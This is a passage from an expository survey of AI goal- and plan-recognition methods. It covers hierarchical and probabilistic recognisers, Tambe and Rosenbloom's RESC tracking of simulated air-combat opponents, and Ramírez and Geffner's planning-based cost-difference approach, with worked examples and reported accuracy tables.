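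Some wrong answers arose because the observed actions fit more than one goal, not because of the planner. After a cook has made a starter and a main course, for example, nobody can tell whether a dessert will follow. In Monroe, recognition was poor for the goal of providing a certain person with temporary heating. The method for it has two steps, getting electricity to the person's location and turning on the heat there. Neither step mentions the person, so if two people are in the same place, the plans for helping them are identical, and no recogniser could tell which of them the agent wants to help. Höller and colleagues point out that the method is fine for planning, its original purpose.

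### Adding probabilities to the planner

The planner returns one goal and doesn't show how close the others came. In April 2026, Zhang, Ip and colleagues published *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, which assigns probabilities to the goals. They model an agent much like PHATT's. It breaks its goal down into actions, preferring lower-cost methods, and then does the actions one at a time, choosing with equal probability among those available. The observer sees some or all of these actions and doesn't know how far through the plan the agent is.

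Summing over all possible plans is infeasible, so Zhang and colleagues use two for each goal. One is the best plan that contains the observations, and the other is the best plan without that requirement. If the first is nearly as probable as the second, the agent has acted about as one would expect of someone with that goal.

In an invented example, the lowest-cost plan for goal A costs 5, but the lowest-cost plan for A that fits the observations costs 8. Goal B has only one plan, which fits the observations and costs 9. A recogniser that looks for the lowest-cost fitting plan chooses A, even though an agent pursuing A would have chosen a plan that costs 3 more than necessary. The observed actions are exactly what an agent pursuing B would have done. Zhang and colleagues also test a simplified formula in which the likelihood is e^(−extra cost). This gives e⁻³, or about 0.05, for A and 1 for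 B. With equal priors, B has a probability of 0.95.

Two planner runs for each of a thousand meals would still take too long. The program therefore asks for a plan that fits the observations, strikes that goal off the list and asks again, until it has five goals. Only these five receive a probability. The percentages of correct answers in Kitchen, when the observer misses nothing, were:

| Part of the plan observed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
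|---|---|---|---|---|
| Höller and colleagues, only answer | 6.0 | 32.6 | 80.9 | 91.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, simplified formula, first choice | 6.0 | 32.6 | 80.9 | 91.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, full model, first choice | 10.5 | 44.0 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, full model, top three | 19.8 | 71.8 | 97.4 | 96.3 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the gains in the last row, but these are hard to interpret because a recogniser with three guesses has a large advantage over one with a single guess. On first choices, the full model does better early in the plan and worse later. When the observer misses a fifth of the actions, the full model's first choice is right 66 per cent of the time at the 80 per cent mark, against 86 per cent for the older method. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to the test plans, which came from planners that favour low-cost plans, whereas the agent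 in the full model doesn't always choose them. The probabilities also take longer to compute, about 24 seconds per problem instead of 5.

Their results on Monroe look better, but they again compared the new method's top three guesses with the older method's single guess. With a tenth of the plan observed, the new method's top three included the true goal 65 per cent of the time, while the older method was right 30 per cent of the time. They also left out problems on which the older method took more than 500 seconds.

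Stray actions cause a different kind of error. Zhang and colleagues took a record of a cook making spaghetti carbonara and inserted one action, adding milk to a second pan. Höller and colleagues' recogniser returned carbonara and vanilla pudding as the goals. When the inserted action was adding spaghetti to a third pan, the recogniser found no answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that their framework would keep carbonara as a possibility if the planner could insert actions from outside the hierarchy, but they had no such planner to test this with. Older systems could already handle stray actions, although Zhang and colleagues describe their framework as the first hierarchical one to do so. Yappr, for example, can treat any action as a goal of its own, which makes the explanation less probable but doesn't rule it out.

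### What someone has to write first

Someone has to write the hierarchy before any of these programs can run. For the intruder, that means listing the actions, the larger tasks, every method for each task and the order of the steps. The writer must also decide which tasks an agent might pursue for their own sake. To infer hidden steps, the recogniser needs a list of which actions leave visible effects, such as deleted logs. An HTN planner needs the preconditions and effects of every action, the starting state and the candidate goals.

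PHATT needs a prior probability for each goal, a probability for each method and a rule for how the agent picks its next step. Zhang and colleagues' approach needs priors for the goals, a cost for each method and an assumption about how far the agent has probably got. Goldman and colleagues made everything equal in most of their examples, and Zhang and colleagues did so throughout Kitchen. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but a company watching its network can hardly assume that every kind of attack is equally common.

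The tests also don't cover incomplete hierarchies. The plans in Kitchen and in the 2008 timing experiments came from the same hierarchies that the recognisers used, and Höller and colleagues based their version of Monroe largely on the hierarchy that had generated its plans. So no agent in these tests used a method that the hierarchy's author had not thought of. A real intruder may well do so, and the accuracy figures don't measure how well the recognisers would perform in that case.

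The author's choices also determine what the answer means. Goldman and colleagues label their results as probabilities that the agent "intends" something, but they warn readers not to make too much of their terms. By "goal" and "method" they mean "nothing more than disjunctive and conjunctive nodes in the plan graph", so a goal is a point where the hierarchy offers alternatives. Their modelled agent does resemble one with intentions, because it settles on its goals before acting and sticks to them. But the model assumes this commitment, and the recogniser cannot test whether the real agent is committed to anything. The complaint by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues applies to PHATT too on this point.

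Some of the work of writing a plan library is unnecessary when the observed agent is a program, or was trained from the same manual as the observer. *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (Huber, Durfee and Wellman, 2013; first presented in 1994) starts from plans already written for an agent to carry out. Its example is a pair of military scouts who take turns to move forward and keep watch. The method converts the scouts' procedures into a Bayesian network, with a node for each goal and each action. Further nodes represent what the observer sees, since a scout who enters a grove may or may not be taking cover. The plans determine the network's structure but not its probabilities, because a program can carry out a plan without any data on how often it is used. Huber and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities by judgement, counting how often the actions occur in practice,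 or, if nothing better is available, treating the alternatives as equally likely.

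## A simulated pilot that tracks its opponent with its own decision rules

Huber and colleagues had to convert the scouts' procedures into a network before a recogniser could use them. Milind Tambe and Paul Rosenbloom skipped the conversion. Their observer runs the procedures as if it were the other agent, and checks whether the other agent acts as predicted. *RESC* (Tambe and Rosenbloom, 1995) used this method for automated pilots in a commercial air-combat simulator that the military had already used in an exercise with expert human pilots. RESC stands for "REal-time Situated Commitments", which refers to the observer's commitment to one interpretation of what it sees, not the observed agent's commitments to its goals.

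Tutoring software already used the basic idea, called *model tracing*. The program runs a model of a student and compares the model's next step with the student's. Tambe and Rosenbloom point out that this work mostly dealt with static problems, whereas in air combat the situation changes while the observer is still interpreting it.

### The hierarchy that flies the aircraft

Tambe and Rosenbloom built their pilots in Soar, a general architecture for agents. A Soar agent keeps a record of its situation, called a *state*, and applies *operators* to it. An operator can be anything from a whole mission to a small movement of the aircraft, and each has a condition that determines when it is finished. If applying an operator does not finish it, Soar creates a subgoal, and the agent chooses another operator for that subgoal.

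One simulated pilot, D, has a mission to protect its home base for a set time, so its top operator is "execute mission". Because the time isn't up yet, D needs a subgoal, and it chooses to intercept the enemy pilot, L, rather than follow its flight plan or run away. It decides to use a missile but isn't close enough to fire, so it chooses to get into firing position. D keeps choosing more specific operators this way until it reaches "maintain heading", which the aircraft can carry out directly.

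This resembles the task hierarchies of the previous section, but D chooses each operator at the last moment, using everything it knows about the options, instead of following a fixed order. When an operator's finishing condition is met, Soar drops that operator and everything below it. For example, if the mission's time runs out during an interception, the interception ends too.

### Running the hierarchy as somebody else

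To follow L, D runs a second hierarchy with a second state, which holds D's estimate of L's situation. At the moment when L is about to fire a missile, the two hierarchies look like this:

| What D is doing | What D takes L to be doing |
|---|---|
| Execute mission | Execute mission |
| Intercept | Intercept |
| Use missile | Use missile |
| Get into firing position | Make final missile manoeuvre |
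| … | Point at target |
| Maintain heading | Start and maintain a turn |

The bottom operator on the left controls D's aircraft. The one on the right can't control L's, so D uses it to predict that L will turn towards D. If L does, D accepts the whole column as the explanation: L is turning to point at its target, in order to fire, in order to intercept.

In Tambe and Rosenbloom's main example, this lets D survive a missile that never appears on its radar. The aircraft start 50 miles apart.

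1. L turns onto a collision course. Pilots often do this to get within missile range, so D infers that L may be preparing to fire.
2. D turns 15° to the right, and L turns 15° to the left to stay on a collision course.
3. L comes within range, points its aircraft at D and fires. D sees only the turn. When L's aircraft points straight at D, the "point at target" operator finishes and "push fire button" replaces it. D adds a missile to its picture of the situation and marks it as unlikely.
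4. L turns 35° away. Pilots make this turn, called an *fpole*, after firing, because it slows their approach while their radar can still guide the missile. D's model of L predicted an fpole, so D now marks the missile as likely.
5. D turns until it is flying at 90° to the direction of L's aircraft. This *beam* turn hides it from L's Doppler radar, and the missile loses its guidance.

Meanwhile L is tracking D in the same way. It recognises the beam turn and prepares for the loss of its missile and of radar contact.

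Geib and Goldman's recogniser also inferred hidden actions, but it worked backwards from a later step it had seen. D works forwards and includes the missile when its only evidence of a launch is a single turn. D uses "likely" and "unlikely" only as labels and doesn't calculate a probability from priors and likelihoods.

### Why a list of steps was not enough

According to Tambe and Rosenbloom, work on plan recognition typically assumed that agents "rigidly follow plans step-by-step" in a world where nobody else is acting. They thought this assumption would fail in cases like L's 15° turn to the left. L made the turn because D had just turned right, and would have turned the other way if D had turned left. The turn was not a step in any plan that L had at the start. A plan library would need a separate entry for every such exchange, whereas an operator for holding a collision course can produce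 the correct turn each time from just the current positions and headings of the two aircraft.

In a later article, *Event Tracking in a Dynamic Multiagent Environment*, Tambe and Rosenbloom (1996) list three problems that they say earlier work had not addressed. The observed agents behave flexibly and react to events, they interact continuously, and the observer has to keep up in real time.

The criticism is fair to Kautz and Allen, whose agents never change their minds. It is less fair to the later PHATT, whose agents are more flexible, although the steps open to an intruder still depend on what the intruder has already done, not on how a defender has just responded. RESC is also rigid in that someone has to write the hierarchy by hand, but the order in which the agent uses its manoeuvres is no longer fixed.

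### Assuming the worst

When L turns towards D in step 3, it could be about to fire, starting a 180° turn to run away, or just following its flight plan, unaware that D is there. PHATT would keep all three explanations and give each a probability. D picks one because it has to react before the missile arrives.

If D has to choose quickly between interpretations and has no other way to do so, it picks the one most harmful to itself. If L could be either running away or intercepting, D assumes that L is intercepting. It also assumes that L has the most powerful missiles and radar its aircraft can carry. Tambe and Rosenbloom use this rule sparingly, because if D assumed the worst about everything, its only option would be to flee. For instance, D doesn't automatically assume that L's radar has detected it.

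The rule can be sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one chance in ten that L is about to fire, that D would lose 100 points if shot down, and that D would lose 5 points by evading, whether or not there is a missile. Ignoring the threat would then lose D 10 points on average, so D should evade even though L is probably not attacking. This justifies acting as if L were attacking, but not believing that it is. RESC doesn't separate the two, because it makes the most threatening interpretation D's only account of L and uses it to interpret L's next moves. In *The Role of Agent-Modeling in Agent Robustness*, Kaminka, Tambe and Hopper (1998) say explicitly that RESC chooses the biggest threat and not the most likely explanation. They also describe a related method, RESL, which can keep several hypotheses open. In preliminary work, they had used it to identify groups of moving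 vehicles by how the group behaves.

D also has two less drastic ways to reduce ambiguity. If it already sees L turning right, it doesn't consider manoeuvres that begin with a left turn. And it ignores differences that don't matter to its own goals. Simulated aircraft often drift off their headings, so when D checks whether L is pointing at it, it disregards errors of up to 5°.

### Repairing a mistake without going back

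Suppose D assumes that L is turning to fire, but L is running away. At first the prediction matches, because both manoeuvres begin with the same turn. It fails when L keeps turning after pointing straight at D. D then drops operators from its model of L one at a time, starting at the bottom, and tries alternatives. Eventually it replaces "intercept" with "run away", which correctly predicts that L will turn towards its home base.

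D tests the alternatives only against the present situation, which the radar keeps updating, so it never reconstructs the past. Tambe and Rosenbloom call this *single-state backtracking*. Ordinary backtracking would return to the moment when L began to turn and reconsider every choice from there. D can rule out many alternatives because they no longer fit the aircraft's current positions, and it can keep flying and fighting while it looks for the right one. D also avoids the growing number of explanations in PHATT, because it holds only one at a time. If the situation stopped changing, the search could become complicated, but D would have more time for it.

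This saving can leave D with false beliefs. In another example, L makes a beam turn, which D at first takes for an fpole, so D infers that L has fired a missile. When L keeps turning, D recognises the beam turn but still believes that the missile was fired. D can't tell whether L was preparing to fire and then changed its mind, or meant to make a beam turn all along. The mistake does no harm here, because an aircraft making a beam turn can't guide a radar-guided missile, and D concludes that the missile is now harmless. In other settings, a false belief left over from an abandoned interpretation could do damage.

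Whether L changed its mind is also a question about L's intention in the strict sense, and D can identify the right manoeuvre without answering it. This gives some support to Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues' claim that such methods don't infer intentions, even though D models L as making the same kinds of choices D makes.

### How well it worked

In Tambe and Rosenbloom's first set of experiments, at most 17 per cent of the operators that D used for tracking were involved in failed predictions. D recovered in time to respond, except when it faced four opponents, couldn't keep up with all of them and was shot down.

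The 17 per cent figure includes only the operator at the bottom of the hierarchy where the prediction failed, so it is not an error rate for recognising goals. A mistake that forced D to replace "intercept" with "run away", for example, would not count against "intercept". Predictions can also match for the wrong reason, as at the start of L's turn to run away.

The second set of experiments used the simulator's built-in opponents, which ran on simpler and less flexible programs. D generally recognised their manoeuvres in time, but in one scenario its worst-case assumption about the opponent's missiles was far from the truth, and tracking failed.

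Tambe and Rosenbloom listed benefits of tracking but did not measure how much it improved D's performance overall, which they considered difficult to do. D can evade missiles it can't see and chase an opponent that is really fleeing. If both pilots are about to fire, D can accept a slightly worse firing position to fire first. Human experts are also more likely to trust D for training if it can explain a fight accurately.

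### Turning to see what the opponent does

Besides interpreting L's actions, D can prompt L to do something informative. Early in the encounter, D doesn't know whether L's radar has detected it. If L turned onto a collision course, D would know that it had, but L may already be on one by chance and have no reason to turn. In that case, D can turn 15 to 20° in a random direction. If L is pursuing D, it has to turn as well to stay on a collision course, which reveals that it has seen D.

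An example, again with invented numbers, shows how much D can learn by turning. Suppose L is equally likely to be pursuing D or unaware of it. While both aircraft fly straight, L behaves the same way in either case, so the probability of pursuit stays at 0.5. Now suppose D turns. A pursuer would follow the turn 90% of the time, and an unaware pilot would happen to make the same turn 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of pursuit rises to about 0.95 if L makes the turn and falls to about 0.10 if L flies straight on.

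The turn may interfere with D's other goals, such as getting into position to fire. Tambe and Rosenbloom found this conflict hard to resolve in general, so D uses only a fixed set of such manoeuvres, supplied by human experts. An opponent that understood the trick could also delay its response, though it would then leave its collision course for a while.

In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, the observer plans how to gather evidence. In the paper's first example, an agent is walking to one of two places, and the observer can put a single monitor on the map. The monitor is more useful on the route to only one of the places. If it goes off, the agent is probably heading there, and if it doesn't, the agent is probably heading for the other place. A monitor on the best route to both places would almost certainly detect the agent, but would reveal little about which place it is heading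 for.

The full method lets the observer move around. It keeps a probability *j* for every combination of the agent's position *s* and goal *g*, and updates it at each step:

*j*ₜ(*s*, *g*) ∝ P(*o*ₜ | *s*, *u*ₜ) × Σ P(*s* | *s*′, *g*) × *j*ₜ₋₁(*s*′, *g*)

The sum runs over the positions *s*′ where the agent may have been one step earlier, to predict where an agent with goal *g* would be now. The first factor is the probability of the observation *o*ₜ, which may be "nothing there", given the observer's position and direction *u*ₜ. Summing *j* over all positions gives the probability of each goal. The observer then looks for moves that will make these probabilities as uneven as possible, measured by the sum of their squares. Three equally likely goals score 0.33, while probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.66.

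The tests used grids with three candidate goals and an observer that could see only a small area in front of it. The agent chose its routes based on costs that the observer didn't know, so the routes could look inefficient. The table shows how often the observer assigned the true goal a final probability above 0.5.

| How the observer moved | Small grid, agent starts near | Small grid, agent starts far | Large grid, agent starts near | Large grid, agent starts far |
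|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Searched for the agent, then followed it | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Went towards the agent's most likely position | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Planned ahead | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

The last two observers used the joint probabilities, and the first two used an older method that ignores moments when the agent is out of sight. When both methods received the same observations, the joint probabilities gave better results in every setting, mainly because failing to see the agent is also evidence. The evidence for planning ahead is weaker. On large grids, the planner looked only about four steps ahead on average, which was often too few to find the agent, and a simple rule did twice as well when the agent started far away. But the planner doesn't need a rule written for the particular domain.

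The method could not have produced D's test turn. It assumes keyhole recognition, in which the observed agent does not react to the observer, but D's turn works only because L reacts. The paper leaves agents that react to the observer for future work. It describes a 2021 study by Gall, Ruml and Keren that comes closer. In that study, the observer changes the environment so that the agent has to reveal its goal sooner, but the study assumes the observer can see everything.

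### The opponent has to fit the model

Tambe and Rosenbloom explain the method as if D and L had identical manoeuvres, but they add that an accurate model of L's manoeuvres is enough. Using D's own hierarchy saves work when the two pilots have had the same training, but D can then easily attribute its own habits to an opponent that doesn't share them. Tambe (1998) says in *Adaptive Agent Tracking in Real-World Multiagent Domains* that tracking accuracy depends critically on the accuracy of the tracker's model.

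In the missile scenario, a single wrong assumption can cause failures even when the hierarchy contains every manoeuvre. If D overestimates the range of L's missiles, it will expect L to fire earlier than it does. A missing manoeuvre is worse, because D cannot find it by backtracking. If the missing manoeuvre begins like a familiar one, D will at first accept the familiar explanation, as Kautz's observer would with the tea.

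D can fail to track a team even when it knows every move each pilot can make. In Tambe and Brodersohn-Ostrovich, *Some Challenges in Tracking Agent Teams*, four fighters approach D and split into two pairs, one turning left and the other right, to trap D in a pincer. D could track each turn separately and still miss the trap, because no single pilot performs the pincer. Tambe and Brodersohn-Ostrovich give D a model of the whole team, including a pincer operator with a left role and a right role. When the group splits, the operator for a single group no longer fits, and D backtracks until it reaches the pincer operator. Once one pair has taken the left role, D can infer that the other has the right role. The team model also reduces the work of tracking several opponents, since D no longer runs a separate model of each pilot. But D has to know beforehand which aircraft form a team, and someone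 has to add the pincer to its operator hierarchy.

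## Ramírez and Geffner: letting a planner replace the library

Tambe and Rosenbloom's simulated pilot could not recognise a pincer attack until somebody added one to its hierarchy. The recogniser in Ramírez and Geffner's *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009) uses no stored plans. It is given a planning domain and a list of candidate goals, and uses a planner to check how well the observed actions fit into an efficient plan for each goal.

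### Fitting the observations into an optimal plan

The 2009 method assumes that the agent always follows an optimal plan. It keeps a candidate goal if at least one optimal plan for that goal contains all the observed actions in the same order. The plan may also contain actions that the observer missed.

An ordinary planner doesn't take observations as input, so Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner write them into the planning problem as extra facts, much as Höller and colleagues later did with numbered tokens. Suppose the observer sees a cook fill a pot and later add spaghetti to it. They add a copy of the action "fill the pot" that also makes the fact "first observation done" true, and a copy of "add the spaghetti" that requires that fact and also makes "second observation done" true. The planner must reach the original goal and make both new facts true.

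The recogniser compares the minimum plan costs for the enlarged and original goals. If they are equal, the observations fit into an optimal plan for the original goal, and the recogniser keeps that goal as a candidate.

In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent spells a word with a tower of lettered blocks, and the candidates are *year*, *yeast* and *tray*. At the start all six blocks stand in one tower, with S on top, then T, A, R, E and Y. The observer sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E, and then pick T up from the table. An agent building any of the three words has to move T and R out of the way, but picking T up again is useful only for *tray*, where T goes on top. In *yeast* T is at the bottom, and *year* doesn't use it, so including the third action would make the shortest plan for either word longer, which leaves *tray* as the only candidate.

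The method can also use evidence other than observed actions. If the observer sees only a fact, such as a lit hob, the recogniser can add a dummy action that requires that fact and treat it as observed. If the observer would certainly have noticed an action but didn't, the recogniser can delete that action from the domain before running the planner. This gives the method some of PHATT's ability to use steps the agent didn't take as evidence.

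But one wasted step can rule out the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner later gave an example in which an agent walks across a grid towards one of six places and doesn't take a shortest path to any of them. The 2009 method rules out all six, including the place where the agent ends up.

### The cost difference

A year later, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner replaced the yes-or-no test with probabilities. They also simplified how they record the observations, so the actions no longer need special copies. Filling the pot always makes "first observation done" true, and adding the spaghetti makes "second observation done" true if the first fact already holds. At the end of any plan, the last of these facts is true exactly when the plan contains the observed sequence in order.

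The recogniser can therefore make an unmodified planner satisfy the observations or avoid them. It runs the planner twice for each goal, first requiring the last fact to be true and then requiring it to be false. A plan from the second run may still contain some of the observed actions, but not the complete sequence. The difference between the two costs is

D = cost(G, with O) − cost(G, without O),

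and the likelihood of the observations is

P(O | G) = e^(−bD) / (1 + e^(−bD)).

If the observations lie on the lowest-cost route to the goal, D is negative and the likelihood is above 0.5, whereas a detour makes D positive and the likelihood below 0.5. If the agent cannot reach the goal without the observed actions, the second cost is infinite and the likelihood is 1. The positive number *b* sets how rational the observer takes the agent to be. A large *b* makes even a small detour strong evidence against a goal, while a *b* close to zero keeps every likelihood close to 0.5, so the observations hardly matter.

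Here are two goals with invented costs, equal priors and *b* = 1:

| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan with the observations | 8 | 12 |
| Cheapest plan without them | 10 | 8 |
| D | −2 | 4 |
| Likelihood | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Posterior | 98% | 2% |

With *b* = 0.1, the posterior for A would be only 58 per cent.

In the grid example, diagonal moves cost √2 and other moves cost 1. After six steps, the lowest-cost route to place A that includes the observed moves costs about 11.2, and the lowest-cost route that avoids them costs about 8.1, so D is about 3.2. For place C, D is only about 0.8. With *b* = 1 and equal priors, C is between seven and eight times as probable as A. The agent's actual goal is E, which becomes clearly the most probable by the eleventh step.

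Ramírez and Geffner compare the observed route with one that avoids the observations, rather than with the lowest-cost route. They explain why with an agent that can move only up, down, left or right. It has three possible goals, one directly above it and the others above it to the left and right. The agent first moves up, which is part of a lowest-cost route to all three. An agent heading for the left or right goal could have started sideways at no extra cost, so D is 0 for those goals. To reach the goal directly above without that first move, the agent would have to step aside and back again, so D is −2. With *b* = 1 and equal priors, the goal directly above gets 47 per cent and the others 27 per cent each. The simplified formula that Zhang and colleagues tested uses only extra cost, so it would give all three goals the same probability.

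### What the formula leaves out

The formula follows from two assumptions. The first is that the agent chooses a plan with probability proportional to e^(−b × cost), so higher-cost plans are less likely. The second is that the lowest-cost plan that contains the observations, and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't, are each so much more probable than others of their kind that the recogniser can ignore the rest. Ramírez and Geffner point out where the second assumption fails. Suppose four plans for a goal tie for the lowest cost and only one of them contains the observations. The likelihood should be 0.25, but D is 0, so the formula gives 0.5.

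The formula also can't distinguish a goal from its unavoidable side effects. "Cooked spaghetti" and "cooked spaghetti and a steamy kitchen" have the same plans, so they have the same D. If they start out equally probable, they stay equally probable whatever the value of *b*. This supports the complaint of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, because the calculation can't represent which outcome the cook is acting for.

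On the other hand, a planner copes well with agents that pursue several goals at once. Someone who wants two things may follow a plan that is not the two separate plans combined, and whoever writes a library would have to foresee this. A planner receives both goals together. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* translates libraries into planning domains, even when tasks can contain themselves as steps, but Ramírez and Geffner note that not every domain can be translated into a library.

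### The original experiments

Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2009 method on more than 2,400 problems from four domains. For each problem they computed an optimal plan for a hidden goal and showed the recogniser a random part of it. In 2010 they used six domains, with 15 problems for each domain and observation level. The results for the blocks domain, which had about 20 possible words, were as follows.

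| Part of the plan observed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, optimal planner: words not ruled out | 10.3 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2010, optimal planner: words tied for first place | 6.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2010, fast planner: true word in first place | 0% | 50% | 54% | 73% | 73% |

With an optimal planner, the true word was always among those in the first two rows. This was guaranteed in the 2009 paper, because the observations came from optimal plans and the method keeps every goal that has an optimal plan consistent with them.

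The optimal planner took 20 to 35 minutes per problem in 2010. The fast planner, which stops at the first plan it finds, needed less than a minute, but its plans were often not optimal. Because D is the difference between two plan costs, an error in either cost can change the ranking. A third planner, which kept improving its plans for up to four minutes, ranked the true word first 75 per cent of the time when a tenth of the plan had been observed, and every time when more had been.

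The fast planner did much better elsewhere. Ramírez and Geffner rebuilt one of Geib and Goldman's network-intrusion libraries as a planning domain with up to 20 machines and 180 actions. The hacker could be attempting any of about 15 combinations of attacks. The fast planner always ranked the true combination first, sometimes tied with others, in less than six seconds.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the new formula handles inefficient agents, although tolerating inefficiency was the main reason for it. Only two of the six domains used suboptimal plans, and one of those had two candidate goals and the other three. The recogniser also used the same domain model from which the plans were generated.

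With 20 words as possible goals, two planner runs per goal make 40 runs, and an observer who wants an answer after every action has to repeat them. Later researchers have looked for faster methods. For an agent finding its way across a map, *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) gives a simpler formula that produces identical results in less than half the time, under all but one set of conditions. It also shows how to calculate a radius around each goal within which that goal is certain to be the most probable, without calculating any probabilities. Pereira and Meneguzzi (2016), in *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition*, check which of a goal's landmarks, the facts that every plan for that goal must make true, the agent has already achieved. They report better accuracy than the planner-based method on Ramírez and Geffner's test problems, at about ten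 times the speed.

### Agents that waste effort or fail

The 2010 formula tolerates some waste, but Bayes' rule compares the goals only with one another, so an observer can be fairly confident of one goal even when the agent has acted sensibly for neither. If an agent has wandered so much that D is 20 for one goal and 22 for the other, then with *b* = 1 both likelihoods are about two in a billion or less. But the first is more than seven times the second, so with equal priors the first goal gets a posterior of 88 per cent.

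In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) found that leading recognisers produce counter-intuitive results when agents are inefficient. They define a measure of an agent's likely inefficiency that works even when the observer doesn't know the agent's goal. They also propose a formula that adjusts the confidence of its predictions when the agent appears inefficient, which a fixed *b* cannot do.

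Losing confidence is reasonable when an agent wanders at random, but inefficient behaviour can also be informative. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* discusses Berkovitz's 2018 experiments on how people interpret a robot's movements. In many cases, people identified the goal quickly and correctly from movements that were far from optimal, and took longer with optimal ones. This may be because an exaggerated movement distinguishes the possible goals sooner, as Persiani and Hellström's more legible plans do.

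Ramírez and Geffner's formula handles failed plans worse than wasteful ones. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent in a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. The agent wants the blue gem and uses its first key to get closer to it, without realising that it should have collected two other keys. Because the agent can no longer reach the gem, the cost of the blue gem with these observations is infinite, and the formula assigns the agent's true goal a likelihood of zero.

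Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' answer is to model how the agent plans, including the limits on its planning:

1. The agent draws a random budget, which is the number of states it will consider before it stops planning.
2. It searches for a plan, favouring states that look cheap but with some randomness, until it finds one or the budget runs out.
3. It carries out the plan, which may be only partial, and plans again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

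The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan the agent might be following. As observations arrive, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that match them. It extends a hypothetical plan only when the agent has reached the end of it, so it never has to compute a complete plan for every goal in advance. An agent that can do only a little planning can easily walk into a dead end, so failing to reach a goal no longer rules out that the agent was pursuing it.

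In a pilot study, eight people watched ten runs through the maze, six of which were inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the new recogniser's and 0.51 with those of a version of inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the agent's mistakes as random errors in individual actions. When the agent turned back in one run to fetch a second key, people and the new recogniser switched to the blue gem, but inverse reinforcement learning kept favouring the yellow one because it treats undoing a move as a plausible slip.

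The evidence is promising, but eight people is a small sample, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues didn't run Ramírez and Geffner's formula for comparison. They also tested the recogniser on the behaviour of five people whose way of planning was unknown. After three quarters of the observations, the goal it ranked first was correct 79 per cent of the time in the maze, with three possible gems, and 73 per cent of the time with blocks, with five possible words.

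Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the agent's partial plans its intentions. The label fits this model better than it fits most recognisers, because the modelled agent keeps to a course of action until it has a reason to plan again. But as with PHATT, the observer assumes this persistence and doesn't test for it. The modelled agent also never changes its goal, and the list of possible goals is still fixed in advance.

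### When the description of the actions is wrong

A planner can use only the actions that somebody has described. If a domain leaves out one way of boiling water, or wrongly requires a lid, the true goal may look harder to achieve than it is, or even impossible. *Recognizing the Goals of Uninspectable Agents* reports an example from a test based on the game Minecraft. With complete internal knowledge, a recogniser called PANDA was slightly more accurate than another called AToM. As the researchers removed knowledge, PANDA's accuracy dropped while AToM's stayed close to its maximum.

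Pereira lets a domain's author mark preconditions and effects as merely possible. The author might know that boiling needs a lit hob but be unsure whether it needs a lid. With *K* such marks there are 2^*K* possible complete domains. At the highest level of uncertainty, one of the test domains had more than 10²⁵ on average, which is too many to try. Pereira therefore makes the most optimistic assumption, that the agent can ignore every doubtful precondition and that every fact an action might add does come true. The recogniser looks for landmarks under this assumption.

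Pereira tested this on 15 domains, making between 20 and 80 per cent of the known preconditions and effects doubtful and adding some false possibilities. The score below is F1, which combines the share of returned goals that were right with the share of true goals that the recogniser found, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Share of the description in doubt | 20% | 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful entries ignored | 0.44 | 0.34 |
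| Doubtful entries used | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The improvement is large at both levels, but it depends on the domain's author knowing which entries are doubtful. The observed agent always had the correct domain, and the observer's version had its gaps marked. An incorrect entry that the author believed would still cause recognition errors.

Another approach is to learn the domain from data. Pereira trained neural networks on recorded movements to predict where a vehicle would be after each action, and then tried to use the cost difference with them. A neural network has no list of preconditions and effects to which the recogniser could add facts about the observations, so Pereira changed the costs instead, giving a high cost to staying away from the observed positions in one run and a low cost in the other.

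The results were poor. In the simpler movement domains, with about five candidate goals, the method scored 0.26 and 0.21 at two levels of observation. A score of 1 means the true goal always ranked first with no ties. Mirroring, a method for continuous space that compares routes, scored 0.67 and 0.72 with the same learned models.

The cost difference scored only 0.30 and 0.28 even with the correct model, so the learned models were not the main problem. Pereira attributed the low scores to the planner, which stopped before its routes were close to optimal. Sometimes one of the two costs improved faster than the other, and D changed sign. When Pereira gave the planner ten times as many rounds to improve its routes on a few problems, the method did about as well as mirroring, and sometimes better, but took roughly ten times as long. The fast planner's trouble with the blocks probably has the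 same cause.

### When the agent can't see everything

Both planner methods allow the observer to miss some of the agent's actions. But they assume that the agent and the observer know everything about the starting state, and that each action always has the same effect. Ramírez and Geffner drop both assumptions in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011). A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model in which actions can have random outcomes and the agent sees only part of the world. The agent chooses actions based on its beliefs, which are the probabilities it assigns to possible states of the world.

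In their example, an agent is looking for item A, item B or both, and the items are in three drawers with these probabilities:

| | Drawer 1 | Drawer 2 | Drawer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Item B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

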